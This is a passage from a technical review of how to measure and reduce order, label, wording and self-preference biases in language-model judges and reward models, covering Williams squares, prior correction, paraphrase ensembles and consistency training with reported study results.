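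Adding the reversed rotations removes the precedence cycle. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* does this by showing a judge five score options in five rotations and five reversed rotations, although its stated aim is to put each score in each position equally often, which the five plain rotations would already achieve. In *Hearing the Order* (2025), which tests models that take audio input, a majority vote over all orders gave better results than a vote over rotations, which beat a single order. Precedence effects may explain part of the full vote's gain over rotations, though it also used more calls.

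### Williams squares

For an even number of items, an evaluator can include the reversals without making extra calls. The method comes from experiments that apply several treatments in turn to the same subject, where the effect of one treatment can carry over into the next measurement. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to balance which treatment comes immediately before which. This takes n sequences if the number of treatments n is even and 2n if it is odd. For four answers, a Williams square looks like this:

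| Call | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Like the four rotations, this is a Latin square, because each answer appears once in every row and once in every column. Unlike the rotations, it also puts each answer directly after every other answer exactly once, and ahead of every other answer in exactly two of the four rows. Row 3 is row 1 backwards and row 4 is row 2 backwards, so every precedence cycle cancels.

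The top row starts with A, then takes letters alternately from the start and end of the remaining alphabetical list. For six items it is ABFCED. Each later row replaces every letter in the row above with the next letter in the alphabetical list, and the last letter of that list with A. The evaluator should randomly assign the real answers to the letters for each question, because the guarantees for these designs hold on average over that assignment.

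Experimenters use the same squares with human judges. *edibble* (2023), a paper on software for planning experiments, describes a study in which raters assessed compositions by beginners in Japanese. Three 10 × 10 Williams squares set each rater's reading order, to account for carry-over from one composition to the next.

### Why averages and audits miss the same effects

Rotation divides the 720 orders of six items into 120 groups, each containing the six rotations of one list. A Williams square divides them into a different set of 120 groups of six. In both cases, the random assignment picks one group and the evaluator averages over its six orders.

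Write f(π) for the judge's probabilities under order π, and μ for their mean over all K! orders. Yuan and Yuan's main result relates three mean squared distances:

E = mean of |f(π) − μ|², the total order effect

V = mean of |f(π) − group average|², the disagreement within groups

R = mean of |group average − μ|², the error left after averaging

E = V + R

Averaging over a group of orders removes the differences within the group and keeps the differences between groups. The design's blind spot is the set of order effects that are constant within every group, and R is the size of the judge's order effect inside it. For designs that divide the orders into such groups, the blind spot has K!/m − 1 dimensions, where m is the number of calls. Rotation and the Williams square therefore have blind spots of equal size, with 119 dimensions for six items. The Williams square leaves less error than rotation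 only if real judges have weaker order effects in its blind spot than in rotation's.

By the same equation, an evaluator who audits a judge by comparing its verdicts across rotations measures V but not R. In the three-answer example, E is 9 squared percentage points, V is 0 and R is 9, so the audit would find no disagreement, and averaging over the same three orders would remove none of the order effect.

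A small R limits how often the winner can change. If the average over all orders puts one answer ahead by a margin γ, the chance that the design picks a different answer is at most 2R/γ². With a margin of 0.2, this bound is 15% if R is 0.003 and 40% if R is 0.008.

For any judge, K orders drawn at random without repetition leave (K! − K)/(K(K! − 1)) of the total order effect, which is 16.6% for six items. Rotation therefore does worse than random orders whenever it leaves more than this share of a judge's order effect.

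### Rotation and Williams squares on seven models

Yuan and Yuan tested these designs on seven open-weight models. They fixed their hypotheses, thresholds and data before the main runs, although only internal file records document this. The main test used 500 six-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. In the table, leftover error is R as a share of E. The flip columns show how often the averaged answer changed between two random starting arrangements.

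| Model | Random orders, leftover | Random reversal pairs, leftover | Rotation, leftover | Williams, leftover | Rotation, flips | Williams, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.6% | 12.0% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.5% | 13.6% | 11.1% | 6.6% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 16.0% | 12.4% | 9.1% | 3.6% | 23.3% | 16.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
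| Nemotron-3-30B | 16.7% | 12.5% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.1% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 4.6% | 16.9% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 9.9% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 28.1% | 20.2% |

The Williams square left less error than rotation on all seven models. On the two strongest, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, both from 2026, error fell by 61.2% and 40.0%. Flips fell by 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points across the models.

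These reductions apply to the error that remains after rotation, which is already small. For Qwen3.8-27B, a single order has a mean squared error of 0.060 relative to the average over all orders. Rotation cuts this to 0.008 and the Williams square to 0.003. Accuracy rises from 63.4% with a single order to 67.4% with rotation and 68.4% with the Williams square. Over all seven models, the Williams square was 0.69 points more accurate than rotation, but no individual model's gain was significant after correction for multiple tests.

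Rotation does worse relative to the alternatives as lists grow. With ten options, it left more error than ten random orders on six of the seven models, though in some cases only slightly more. On Qwen3.8-27B, the remaining error was 15.5% with rotation, 9.7% with random orders and 4.2% with the Williams square.

Yuan and Yuan tested judging on RewardBench 2, where five of the models picked the best of four candidate answers. They ran all 24 orders of 500 items, so these figures are exact. The Williams square again left the least error on every judge, for example 4.9% against 10.3% for rotation on Qwen3.8-27B, and 7.7% against 10.2% on Gemma-4-31B. Its accuracy was 0.1 to 1.1 points higher than rotation's. An order and its reverse produced fewer flips than two neighboring rotations on all five judges, so that pair is the better choice when an evaluator can make only two calls. All these results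 come from the probabilities models assign to the option letters, and they may not apply to judges that reason in writing before they decide.

A Williams square also has a weakness. In ABFCED, items two places apart are always adjacent in the alphabetical circle (A and F, B and C, F and E, C and D), and the same is true of all the other rows. Yuan and Yuan also tried an order that avoids this pattern, which for six items starts from ACBEFD. It has the same balance of places, precedence and neighbors, and it left slightly less error than the Williams square in 19 of 21 comparisons with six or more options. The pattern may explain the difference, but they noticed this only after seeing the results, so the explanation needs a fresh test.

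### The registered tests that failed

Five of the eight registered tests failed. One required an accuracy gain over rotation across all models with a p-value below 0.01, but the 0.69-point gain had a p-value of 0.027. Another tested whether precedence cycles explained why rotation left more error than random reversal pairs on Qwen3.8-27B. The differences had the predicted signs, but the corrected p-value was 0.146. The claim that Williams squares reduce leftover error is well supported, but the precedence-cycle explanation remains unconfirmed.

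The other three failures concern prediction. Yuan and Yuan tried to forecast from a small sample how much error each design would leave, but their forecasts ranked the results less accurately than a baseline that used only the number of options. Information about precedence cycles did not help them forecast which design would do better. On the judges, precedence effects measured with one prompt did not predict results with another prompt detectably better than a simpler measure did.

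The test for a reduction in leftover error on the two strongest models passed. Two forecasting tests also passed, but they are weak evidence. In the first, all 13 forecasts of which design would leave less error were correct, but the method made no forecast in the other 71 of 84 cases. In the second, forecasts of the list length at which rotation starts to do worse than random reversal pairs were within one step of the truth for five of seven models, but answering "eight options" every time would have been that close for six.

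### Judges that rate a whole batch

When a judge rates every item in a list, each rating can depend on the previous ones. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three commercial models the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders and asked them to accept or reject each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to about 3 points of that gap could arise even if earlier decisions had no influence, because removing a weak proposal from the pool leaves slightly better ones. But the effect also appeared in all three judges in a statistical model that accounts for each proposal's quality.

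In a Williams square, each item appears equally often in each position and equally often right after each other item. Li and Ding simulated choosing the best of six items, using judges fitted to their data. With a judge modeled on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose acceptance rate varied strongly with position, using the square identified the best item 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points more often than using random orders, for 6, 12 and 18 batches respectively. The square brought no gain with a judge modeled on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose acceptance rate hardly varied with position. Most of the variation comes from the first position, so the benefit shrinks as lists grow. Fitting a model of the order effects to randomly ordered batches worked about as well as the square, and combining the two brought no clear added benefit.

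### Why a perfect average can still be wrong

Averaging over all K! orders recovers μ, which still includes any preference that is the same in every order. If y is the correct answer, written as a probability of 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, then

mean of |group average − y|² = |μ − y|² + R

For Qwen3.8-27B on the six-option questions, the total error under the Williams square was 0.416. Using all 720 orders would remove only R, which made up 0.003 of that total. On the RewardBench 2 items whose verdict depended on order, the Williams square cut Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate from 23.5% to 19.7% but raised its accuracy by only 0.06 points.

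Averaging can also introduce an error when an evaluator compares groups of items. Li and Ding measure a group's quality by the mean log-odds of acceptance, but evaluators usually average acceptance rates. Two proposals with log-odds of −2 and 1 have an average acceptance rate of 42.5%, while two with log-odds of −0.5 have 37.8%, although both pairs have mean log-odds of −0.5. In a simulation with two groups of equal mean quality, averaged acceptance rates put the more varied group ahead in 83.1% of runs with 30 batches and 98.1% with 150. False positives in a test at the 5% level rose from 18.1% to 54.9%, because the extra batches made the estimate of the wrong difference more precise. A Williams square doesn't help, because it reduces variance but not this bias. An evaluator who wants to know which group the judge accepts more often can use the average rates. For comparing mean quality,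 Li and Ding recommend fitting the log-odds model, which kept false positives between 3.8% and 5.5%.

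## Permuting answer labels and score options

When a prompt labels the first answer A and the second B, a judge that keeps choosing A may be biased toward the first position or toward the letter itself. An order swap gives the other answer both the first position and the letter A, so it cancels both biases but doesn't show which one caused the choices. Grading against a printed list of scores adds a third possible bias, toward whichever score is at the top or bottom of the list.

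### Separating the place from the letter

To separate the effect of an answer's label from the effect of its position, an evaluator changes one and holds the other fixed. A label-only test swaps the answers' letters but keeps their order. In an order-only test, the answers move and keep their letters, so the list may start with B. Suppose a judge's scores put answer X ahead of answer Y by 0.3 in log-odds, being listed first adds 1.0 to an answer, and being labeled B adds 0.8.

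| Listed first | Listed second | Log-odds that X wins |
|---|---|---|
| X, labeled A | Y, labeled B | 0.5 |
| Y, labeled A | X, labeled B | 0.1 |
| X, labeled B | Y, labeled A | 2.1 |
| Y, labeled B | X, labeled A | −1.5 |

The judge's preferences for place and letter nearly cancel under the usual labels. The top two rows show the usual order swap. The judge favors X in both, and their mean is the correct 0.3, so the judge looks almost unbiased. Exchanging only the letters moves the log-odds from 0.5 to 2.1, and moving only the answers changes them from 0.5 to −1.5. If an evaluator dropped the letters from the prompt, the whole place effect would show.

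Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, looked for the source of such preferences in 20 models. On the MMLU benchmark, Llama-30B's accuracy was 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was moved to A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was moved to D. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four letters was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters across positions left it at 5.1, while removing the letters cut it to 1.0, so the letters seemed to matter more than the positions. Removing the letters is a less clean test, however, because the model then had to write out its chosen option. In two Llama-2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of three benchmarks, which could happen if the position and letter biases had been cancelling each other out.

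For judges, an answer's position can matter more than its letter. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues ran both tests on a Llama-3.1-8B judge that they had trained to be consistent under order swaps. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, it made the same choice on 79.0% of pairs when only the letters changed and on 45.5% when only the order changed. On PreferenceBench, it was less consistent when only the letters changed (62.8%) or only the order changed (66.9%) than when both changed together, as they had in training (87.2%).

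In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey describes tests at the Collective Intelligence Project in which eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Using labels with no natural order, such as ID_123, reduced the bias slightly, by 4 to 7 percentage points. With (A) and (B) as labels, telling the models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second option by over 5 points.

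### Dividing out a label prior

In the same 2023 paper, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues introduced PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation, which needs only one call for most questions. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a label is a product of two factors, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one:

P(label i, given the order) ∝ prior(label i) × belief(option shown at label i)

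The prior is attached to the label and includes any preference for the label's position. The belief is about the option itself and does not change when the options are reordered.

PriDe first takes a small sample of the questions, for example 5%, and asks each one in every rotation. Over a full rotation, the beliefs add the same total to every label's log-probability, so the differences that remain come from the prior:

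prior(label i) ∝ exp(mean of log P(label i, given the order) over all rotations)

PriDe averages these priors over the sampled questions. It then asks each remaining question once and divides:

corrected P(option at label i) ∝ P(label i) / prior(label i)

Suppose a judge gives label A a probability of 0.8 in one order of a pair and 0.6 in the other. The formula gives a prior of 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. If A gets 0.65 on the next pair, dividing by the prior and renormalizing lowers it to 0.43, and the verdict changes to B. With two answers, this amounts to estimating the Bradley-Terry model's position term on a few swapped pairs and subtracting it from the rest.

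With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe averages 1.15 calls per question, against four for rotation. On 2023 models, it removed more label bias than rotation or full permutation when all three were limited to the same small number of calls. The estimated priors barely changed as the sample grew from 2% to 20% of the questions. They also transferred between subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

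### Average preference and sensitivity to order

PriDe applies one average prior to every question, which fails if the judge's label preference varies between questions. Suppose a judge gives label A a probability of 90% on one question and 10% on another, whichever order the two answers come in. Each label averages 50% over the two questions, so PriDe changes nothing, even though swapping the answers flips both verdicts.

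*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) defines positional bias as the distance between the labels' average probabilities over all orders and an equal share for every label. It defines permutation sensitivity as the expected distance between the judge's probabilities for the options under two randomly chosen orders. A judge with zero sensitivity also has zero positional bias, but a judge with zero positional bias can still be sensitive to order, even within one question. For example, suppose a judge sees X, Y and Z and always picks the answer listed right after X, or the first answer if X is last. Over the six orders it picks each label twice, so its positional bias is zero, but it is sensitive to order because it picks Y in three orders and Z in the other three.

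In their experiments, Llama-2-7B had a permutation sensitivity of 0.67 on reading-comprehension questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Equalizing the average label shares over all questions lowered it only to 0.58. Equalizing them for each question separately lowered it to 0.35, and averaging all 24 orders lowered it to zero. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 61.9%, 66.7% and 68.3%, respectively. The per-question correction needs all 24 orders, just as averaging does, but its larger effect shows that much of the label preference was specific to the question. A correction shared across questions works better where the preference is stable. When FlanT5-11B compared summaries for coherence, the shared correction cut sensitivity from 0.42 to 0.16 and raised accuracy from 61.6% to 67.2%.

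Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, derive an exact relation between uneven label use and flips. If every option appears equally often in every place, a question whose answer never changes contributes equally to every label. Only questions that flip can make the label shares uneven, so

standard deviation of label shares = flip rate × skew

Here the flip rate is the share of questions, rather than answer pairs, that flip, and the skew is the standard deviation of the label shares among those questions. A model with many flips spread over all the labels can therefore get the same bias score as a model with a few flips that all go to A.

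Ok and colleagues used this to compare corrections on 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. One alternative to PriDe was the reversal product, which multiplies the two probabilities each option gets when the options are listed in one order and then in reverse. The table covers questions with at least three options.

| Method | Accuracy range across correct letters | Model pairs whose ranking changes with order | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions with one fixed wrong answer |
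|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe lowered the skew by about a third but left the flip rate unchanged. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) likewise criticizes calibration methods in general because they apply the same correction in every order and so cannot ensure consistent answers. The reversal product removed about a third of the flips but uses a second call, and part of its consistency came from settling on wrong answers. It also cannot remove a preference that is equal on mirrored letters, such as favoring A and D over B and C.

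PriDe has had mixed results on judging benchmarks. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues found that it raised the consistency of an untrained Llama-3.1-8B from 31.5% to 52.8% on RewardBench but lowered it from 34.8% to 16.2% on JudgeBench. With Qwen3-32B, consistency rose by 1.4 to 3.9 points on all four benchmarks. PriDe can remove a stable label preference with little extra compute, but an evaluator who needs individual verdicts to stay the same when the options are reordered has to run the judge on more orders.

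### The order of scores in a rubric

A grading rubric usually lists the possible scores with a description of each. When an evaluator reorders the list, each score keeps its description, so only their positions in the list change. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, from February 2026, tested this reordering on six open-weight judges, using four datasets of stories, summaries and chatbot answers.

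Across the ten balanced orders, a judge unaffected by position would choose the score in each of the five positions 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score printed last 31.4% of the time and the one printed first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the last score 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Five of the six judges had the least bias with three or five possible scores, rather than two or nine. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

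The experimenters then compared three ways to use ten calls per item: the ten balanced orders, ten random orders, and the standard order repeated ten times. Scores from balanced orders correlated better with human ratings than scores from the repeated order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and significantly worse in none. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on the summaries. Balanced and random orders were statistically indistinguishable in 10 of the 12 combinations. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%, so a few different orders are enough for most purposes. Repeating the standard order ten times gave only 8%.

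The order matters more when the scores are used to pick a winner. With four candidates per prompt, switching from the standard order to the balanced average changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. For GPT-OSS-120B, the range was 21% to 38% even though it had the least average bias of the judges, which again shows that a judge can have a small average preference and still be highly sensitive to order. Some of these changes may come from ties, which are common among single whole-number scores and rarer among averages.

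Reordering the scores leaves other effects in place. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria had a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests and moved one criterion's mean score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Reordering also doesn't remove a general tendency to award 4s, because a 4 means the same thing wherever it appears. Averaging over different symbols for the scores isn't safe either, since new symbols may change how the judge uses the scale. Padolsey found that the same text got an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E.

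### Position lock

Averaging can also hide that a model's choice has nothing to do with the content. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (July 2026), Won, Jang and Kim gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options and no right answer, such as consistency against mercy. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times with a single letter. Each option was labeled A in half of these draws and B in the other half, which is called counterbalancing.

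A common summary of such data is an index of how strongly the model commits, which Won and colleagues call extremity:

extremity = mean over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of draws in which the model chose a given option. The index is 1 for a model that always picks the same option and 0 for one that splits evenly. But a model that always answers "B" also scores 0, because it picks each option in exactly half the draws. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times and so got the same score as a perfectly indecisive model. Won and colleagues count a dilemma as position-locked if the model's most frequent letter is the same under both labelings.

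The three models with the lowest extremity were measured again through other access paths. The table gives the share of locked dilemmas, with extremity in brackets.

| Model | Original client | Direct interface, reasoning off | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.22 (0.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 (0.48) | 0.28 (0.79) | 0.17 (0.67) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 (0.06) | – | 0.22 (0.63) |

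Opus's share of locked dilemmas fell as the access path allowed more reasoning, but reasoning cannot explain the whole fall. More than half of it, and all of the rise in extremity, came with the first step, which replaced Anthropic's command-line client with the direct interface and kept reasoning off. Even with reasoning at maximum effort, Opus used it on only 127 of 720 draws. The client's system prompt may be part of the cause, since adding a similar prompt to the direct interface also shifted Opus's choices, though not toward the pattern seen in the client.

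Across the nine models, the locked share and extremity correlate at −0.986, partly by construction. A locked dilemma usually has P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the extremity index, so extremity can hardly exceed one minus the locked share. The repeated measurements are better evidence because they show the same model changing from one reading to another.

Some dilemmas also look locked by chance. If a model is undecided, 20 draws under each labeling will produce the same most frequent letter 33.9% of the time, or on about 6 of 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 locked dilemmas and Opus's 11 are clearly above this level, but Sonnet's 9 are not clearly above it. Claude Opus 5, a later model tested in English, was locked on at most one dilemma at every effort setting, including two settings where it never used reasoning.

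Pairwise judges can also lock, as Claude-Haiku-4.5 did on most of the news summaries in the study by Zhang and colleagues. When a judge locks, averaging and the tie rule both make the two answers look equally good.

### What to report beside an averaged verdict

An evaluator who publishes an average over orders or labels should also publish the results for each version. For comparisons, these results show how often the verdict flips, which label or position the flipped verdicts favor, and how many items are locked. The evaluator should report the locked share alongside the share expected by chance. A near-even average is weak evidence about the answers until the evaluator has ruled out a lock. Won and colleagues recommend a separate figure for the unlocked items. For Opus in the original client, extremity was 0.62 on the 7 unlocked dilemmas and 0.17 on the 11 locked ones. The higher figure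 applies only to those 7 dilemmas and cannot replace the average over all 18. Ok and colleagues advise also reporting accuracy where correct answers exist, because a method can lower the flip rate by making wrong answers consistent.

The report should also name the model version, the client, the reasoning setting, the language of the prompt, and the labels and orders used. It should count refusals separately. Opus declined to give a single letter on 74 of 720 draws through the direct interface and on none through the original client. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged on 26 of its draws for one dilemma, and Won and colleagues' first parser picked an A or a B out of the text of these replies. This made the dilemma look locked until a stricter rule discarded the replies.

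## Paraphrasing the instructions or the answers

An evaluator can paraphrase either the instructions or the answer in a grading prompt. If the verdict changes when only the instructions are reworded, the change is due to the judge, since the answer is the same. A changed verdict is harder to interpret after the answer is paraphrased, because the new wording may have made the answer better or worse and the new verdict may be correct.

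Unlike answer orders, the possible paraphrases can't all be listed and averaged over, so the result depends on who writes them. Suppose a judge gives an answer 7 points in plain wording and 9 in formal wording. The average is 7.4 with four plain versions and one formal one, and 8.6 with the opposite mix, and neither mix is more correct. Adding more paraphrases by the same writer makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the effect of that writer's usual style.

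### Rewording the instructions

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items, each under two instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Each judge also saw the same wording twice, which shows how often it disagrees with itself. The measure is the agreement across wordings minus the agreement on a repeated wording. If the judge gives label k with probability p(k) under one wording and q(k) under the other, the expected value is

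−½ × sum over k of (p(k) − q(k))²

A judge that always answers yes under one wording and no under the other scores −1. One that answers yes 70% of the time under the first and 30% under the second scores only −0.16, because random variation hides much of the effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore ignore results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

Rewording the instructions lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points on rating the coherence of summaries, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on choosing the better response and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant passage. Coherence was rated on a five-point scale, which leaves more room for small shifts, and merging the scores into high and low reduced the drop to 7.4 points. Agreement on coherence fell by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 33.2 for Llama-3-8B. Layout may explain some of the drop, since the templates also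 put the text being evaluated in different places. Nobody independently checked that the final pairs of instructions call for the same judgment.

Repeating calls to the judge with the same wording doesn't remove that wording's effect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test, with 10 questions and 20 calls per wording, in which the majority verdict on several questions changed between two wordings.

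*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of wording ensembles. It tested five models on 12 datasets, using the original instructions and four paraphrases by Claude 3 Opus. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.89 when an identical prompt was repeated. Across wordings, the results by task average 0.40, although the text of the paper gives 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

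Rewording changes a ranking only if it affects some answers more than others. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models under each wording and found no changes on one set of dialogues. On factual questions from SQuAD v2, 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. Yet judges were more self-consistent on factual correctness than on most other tasks, so a judge can be fairly stable on single items and still give an unstable ranking.

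The study then combined the five verdicts in several ways. The table shows the correlation with human scores.

| Dataset | Original wording only | Majority vote | Average of five | Only items where over half agree | Same, with the average for other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

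Subasic and colleagues favor the rule that requires more than half of the wordings to agree. This rule drops items without a majority, which make up 41% of the items on rating tasks and are probably the hardest. When those items are included, the rule does worse than a plain average on two of the three datasets, so the average is the better choice for an evaluator who needs a score for every item.

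The study didn't compare five wordings with five samples from one wording, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from varying the wording. The judges ran with almost no randomness. At a more usual level of randomness, repeated calls with one wording agreed at only 0.39, so repetition alone might have helped there too.

To save calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when one wording is enough. They estimate this cuts the average from five calls to two. But their calculation applies the classifier's success rate on stable items to all items. On rating tasks, where the original wording matched the consensus only 44% of the time, the same figures give about three calls.

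### Rewriting the answers

An evaluator can score several paraphrases of each answer and average the results, or rewrite all the answers in one style. A developer can instead train a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase the same score, so that the answers don't have to be rewritten later.

With either kind of rewriting, the result depends on what the rewriter does to the content. The score of a rewrite is roughly

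score = quality of the original + change in quality + bonus for the rewriter's style

If the same rewriter paraphrases every answer, any bonus the judge gives for its style roughly cancels in a comparison, but changes in quality cancel only if they are equal across answers. A rewriter that corrects slips helps weak answers more than strong ones, which narrows the quality gap between them. Averaging over more rewrites removes the effect of random changes but not systematic ones, such as always dropping a qualification.

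*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for questions with a short answer. A language model writes two responses that must be identical except for the answer, which it marks with tags. Differences in style then can't affect the verdict, but the procedure also discards the reasoning, so it can't be used when the judge should also assess the explanation.

### reWordBench and consistency training

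*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models keep their preferences when the text changes in ways that shouldn't matter. It started from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and applied 28 transformations. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate natural variation, including paraphrases, typos and translation into Spanish and back. The rest target particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program. A few are adversarial, such as one that adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one.

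All ten reward models lost accuracy, and some transformations pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the final answer appears in a box in every correct solution and under a heading in every wrong one. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case, which suggests that the reward model had partly learned to recognize the format. The classifier with the best original accuracy no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations.

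Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on human scores and on paraphrases by Llama-3-70B. For an answer y with human score s and paraphrase y′, training minimizes

(r(y) − s)² + α · (r(y) − r(y′))²

where r is the reward model's score and α, set to 10, is the weight on consistency. In the table, each arrow runs from standard training to consistency training, and drops are in percentage points.

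| Subset | Original accuracy | Accuracy after transformation | Drop, all transformations | Drop, paraphrases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

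The training roughly halved the drop in accuracy on the two chat subsets, and it helped even with transformations it didn't include. But the drop also shrinks when the original accuracy is lower. On Chat Hard, lower original accuracy accounts for more than half of the improvement, and on Safety the new model was less accurate both before and after transformation.

The drop on paraphrases alone barely changed on Chat Hard and Reasoning, even though the training used paraphrases. One possible reason is that the consistency term treats every paraphrase as equivalent to the original. If the paraphraser blurs a detail that decides whether an answer is correct, the reward model learns to ignore that detail. Chat Hard consists of conversations with such details.

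The trained model was also more useful for choosing outputs. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers or picked answers for further training, the consistent model's choices won up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B judged those comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so part of the advantage could come from preferences that the reward model learned from Llama-3-70B.

### Measuring self-preference

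A judge shows self-preference when it favors text from its own model or model family. This bias is a good test of paraphrasing answers because style could reveal which model wrote an answer, and authorship is irrelevant to quality. It is also hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models from 2026 each answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight judges showed the effect. Removing the scoring criteria didn't eliminate the effect, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by only 0.09 positions.

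The judges can't all be right. They place their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges do. Since the positions in a ranking of eight answers average 4.5, this gap means that judges put their own answers at about 3.4 on average. Any single correct ranking would put the same eight answers at an average of 4.5, so the judges together overrate their own work by about one position. Random guessing can't explain this, because it would also give an average of 4.5.

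Guessing does inflate other measures. Many studies count how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's correct one, but a judge that couldn't solve the problem may not know which answer is right, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% of its vote, but only 0.3 percentage points of that were specific to its own answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 65.4% and 23.3 percentage points.

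### Hiding the author

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make a judge's own answers harder to recognize. They used reading-comprehension questions that the judge had answered wrongly and another model had answered correctly, and kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Judges tended to prefer the wrong answers that they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

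Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The share of cases in which the judge picked the correct answer rose from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral-Small-24B, from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi-K2, from 28.3% to 31.4% for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 60.6% to 63.9% for GLM-4.5-Air. The substitutions removed only 4% to 9% of each judge's errors.

The experimenters altered only the judge's own answer, so a general dislike of altered text could look like reduced self-preference. Two checks count against this explanation. Human raters saw no difference in quality on 500 examples, and judges reacted less to the same changes when neither answer was their own. The effect of altering both answers, as symmetrization requires, remains untested. Overall accuracy, which includes cases where the judge's own answer was correct, rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

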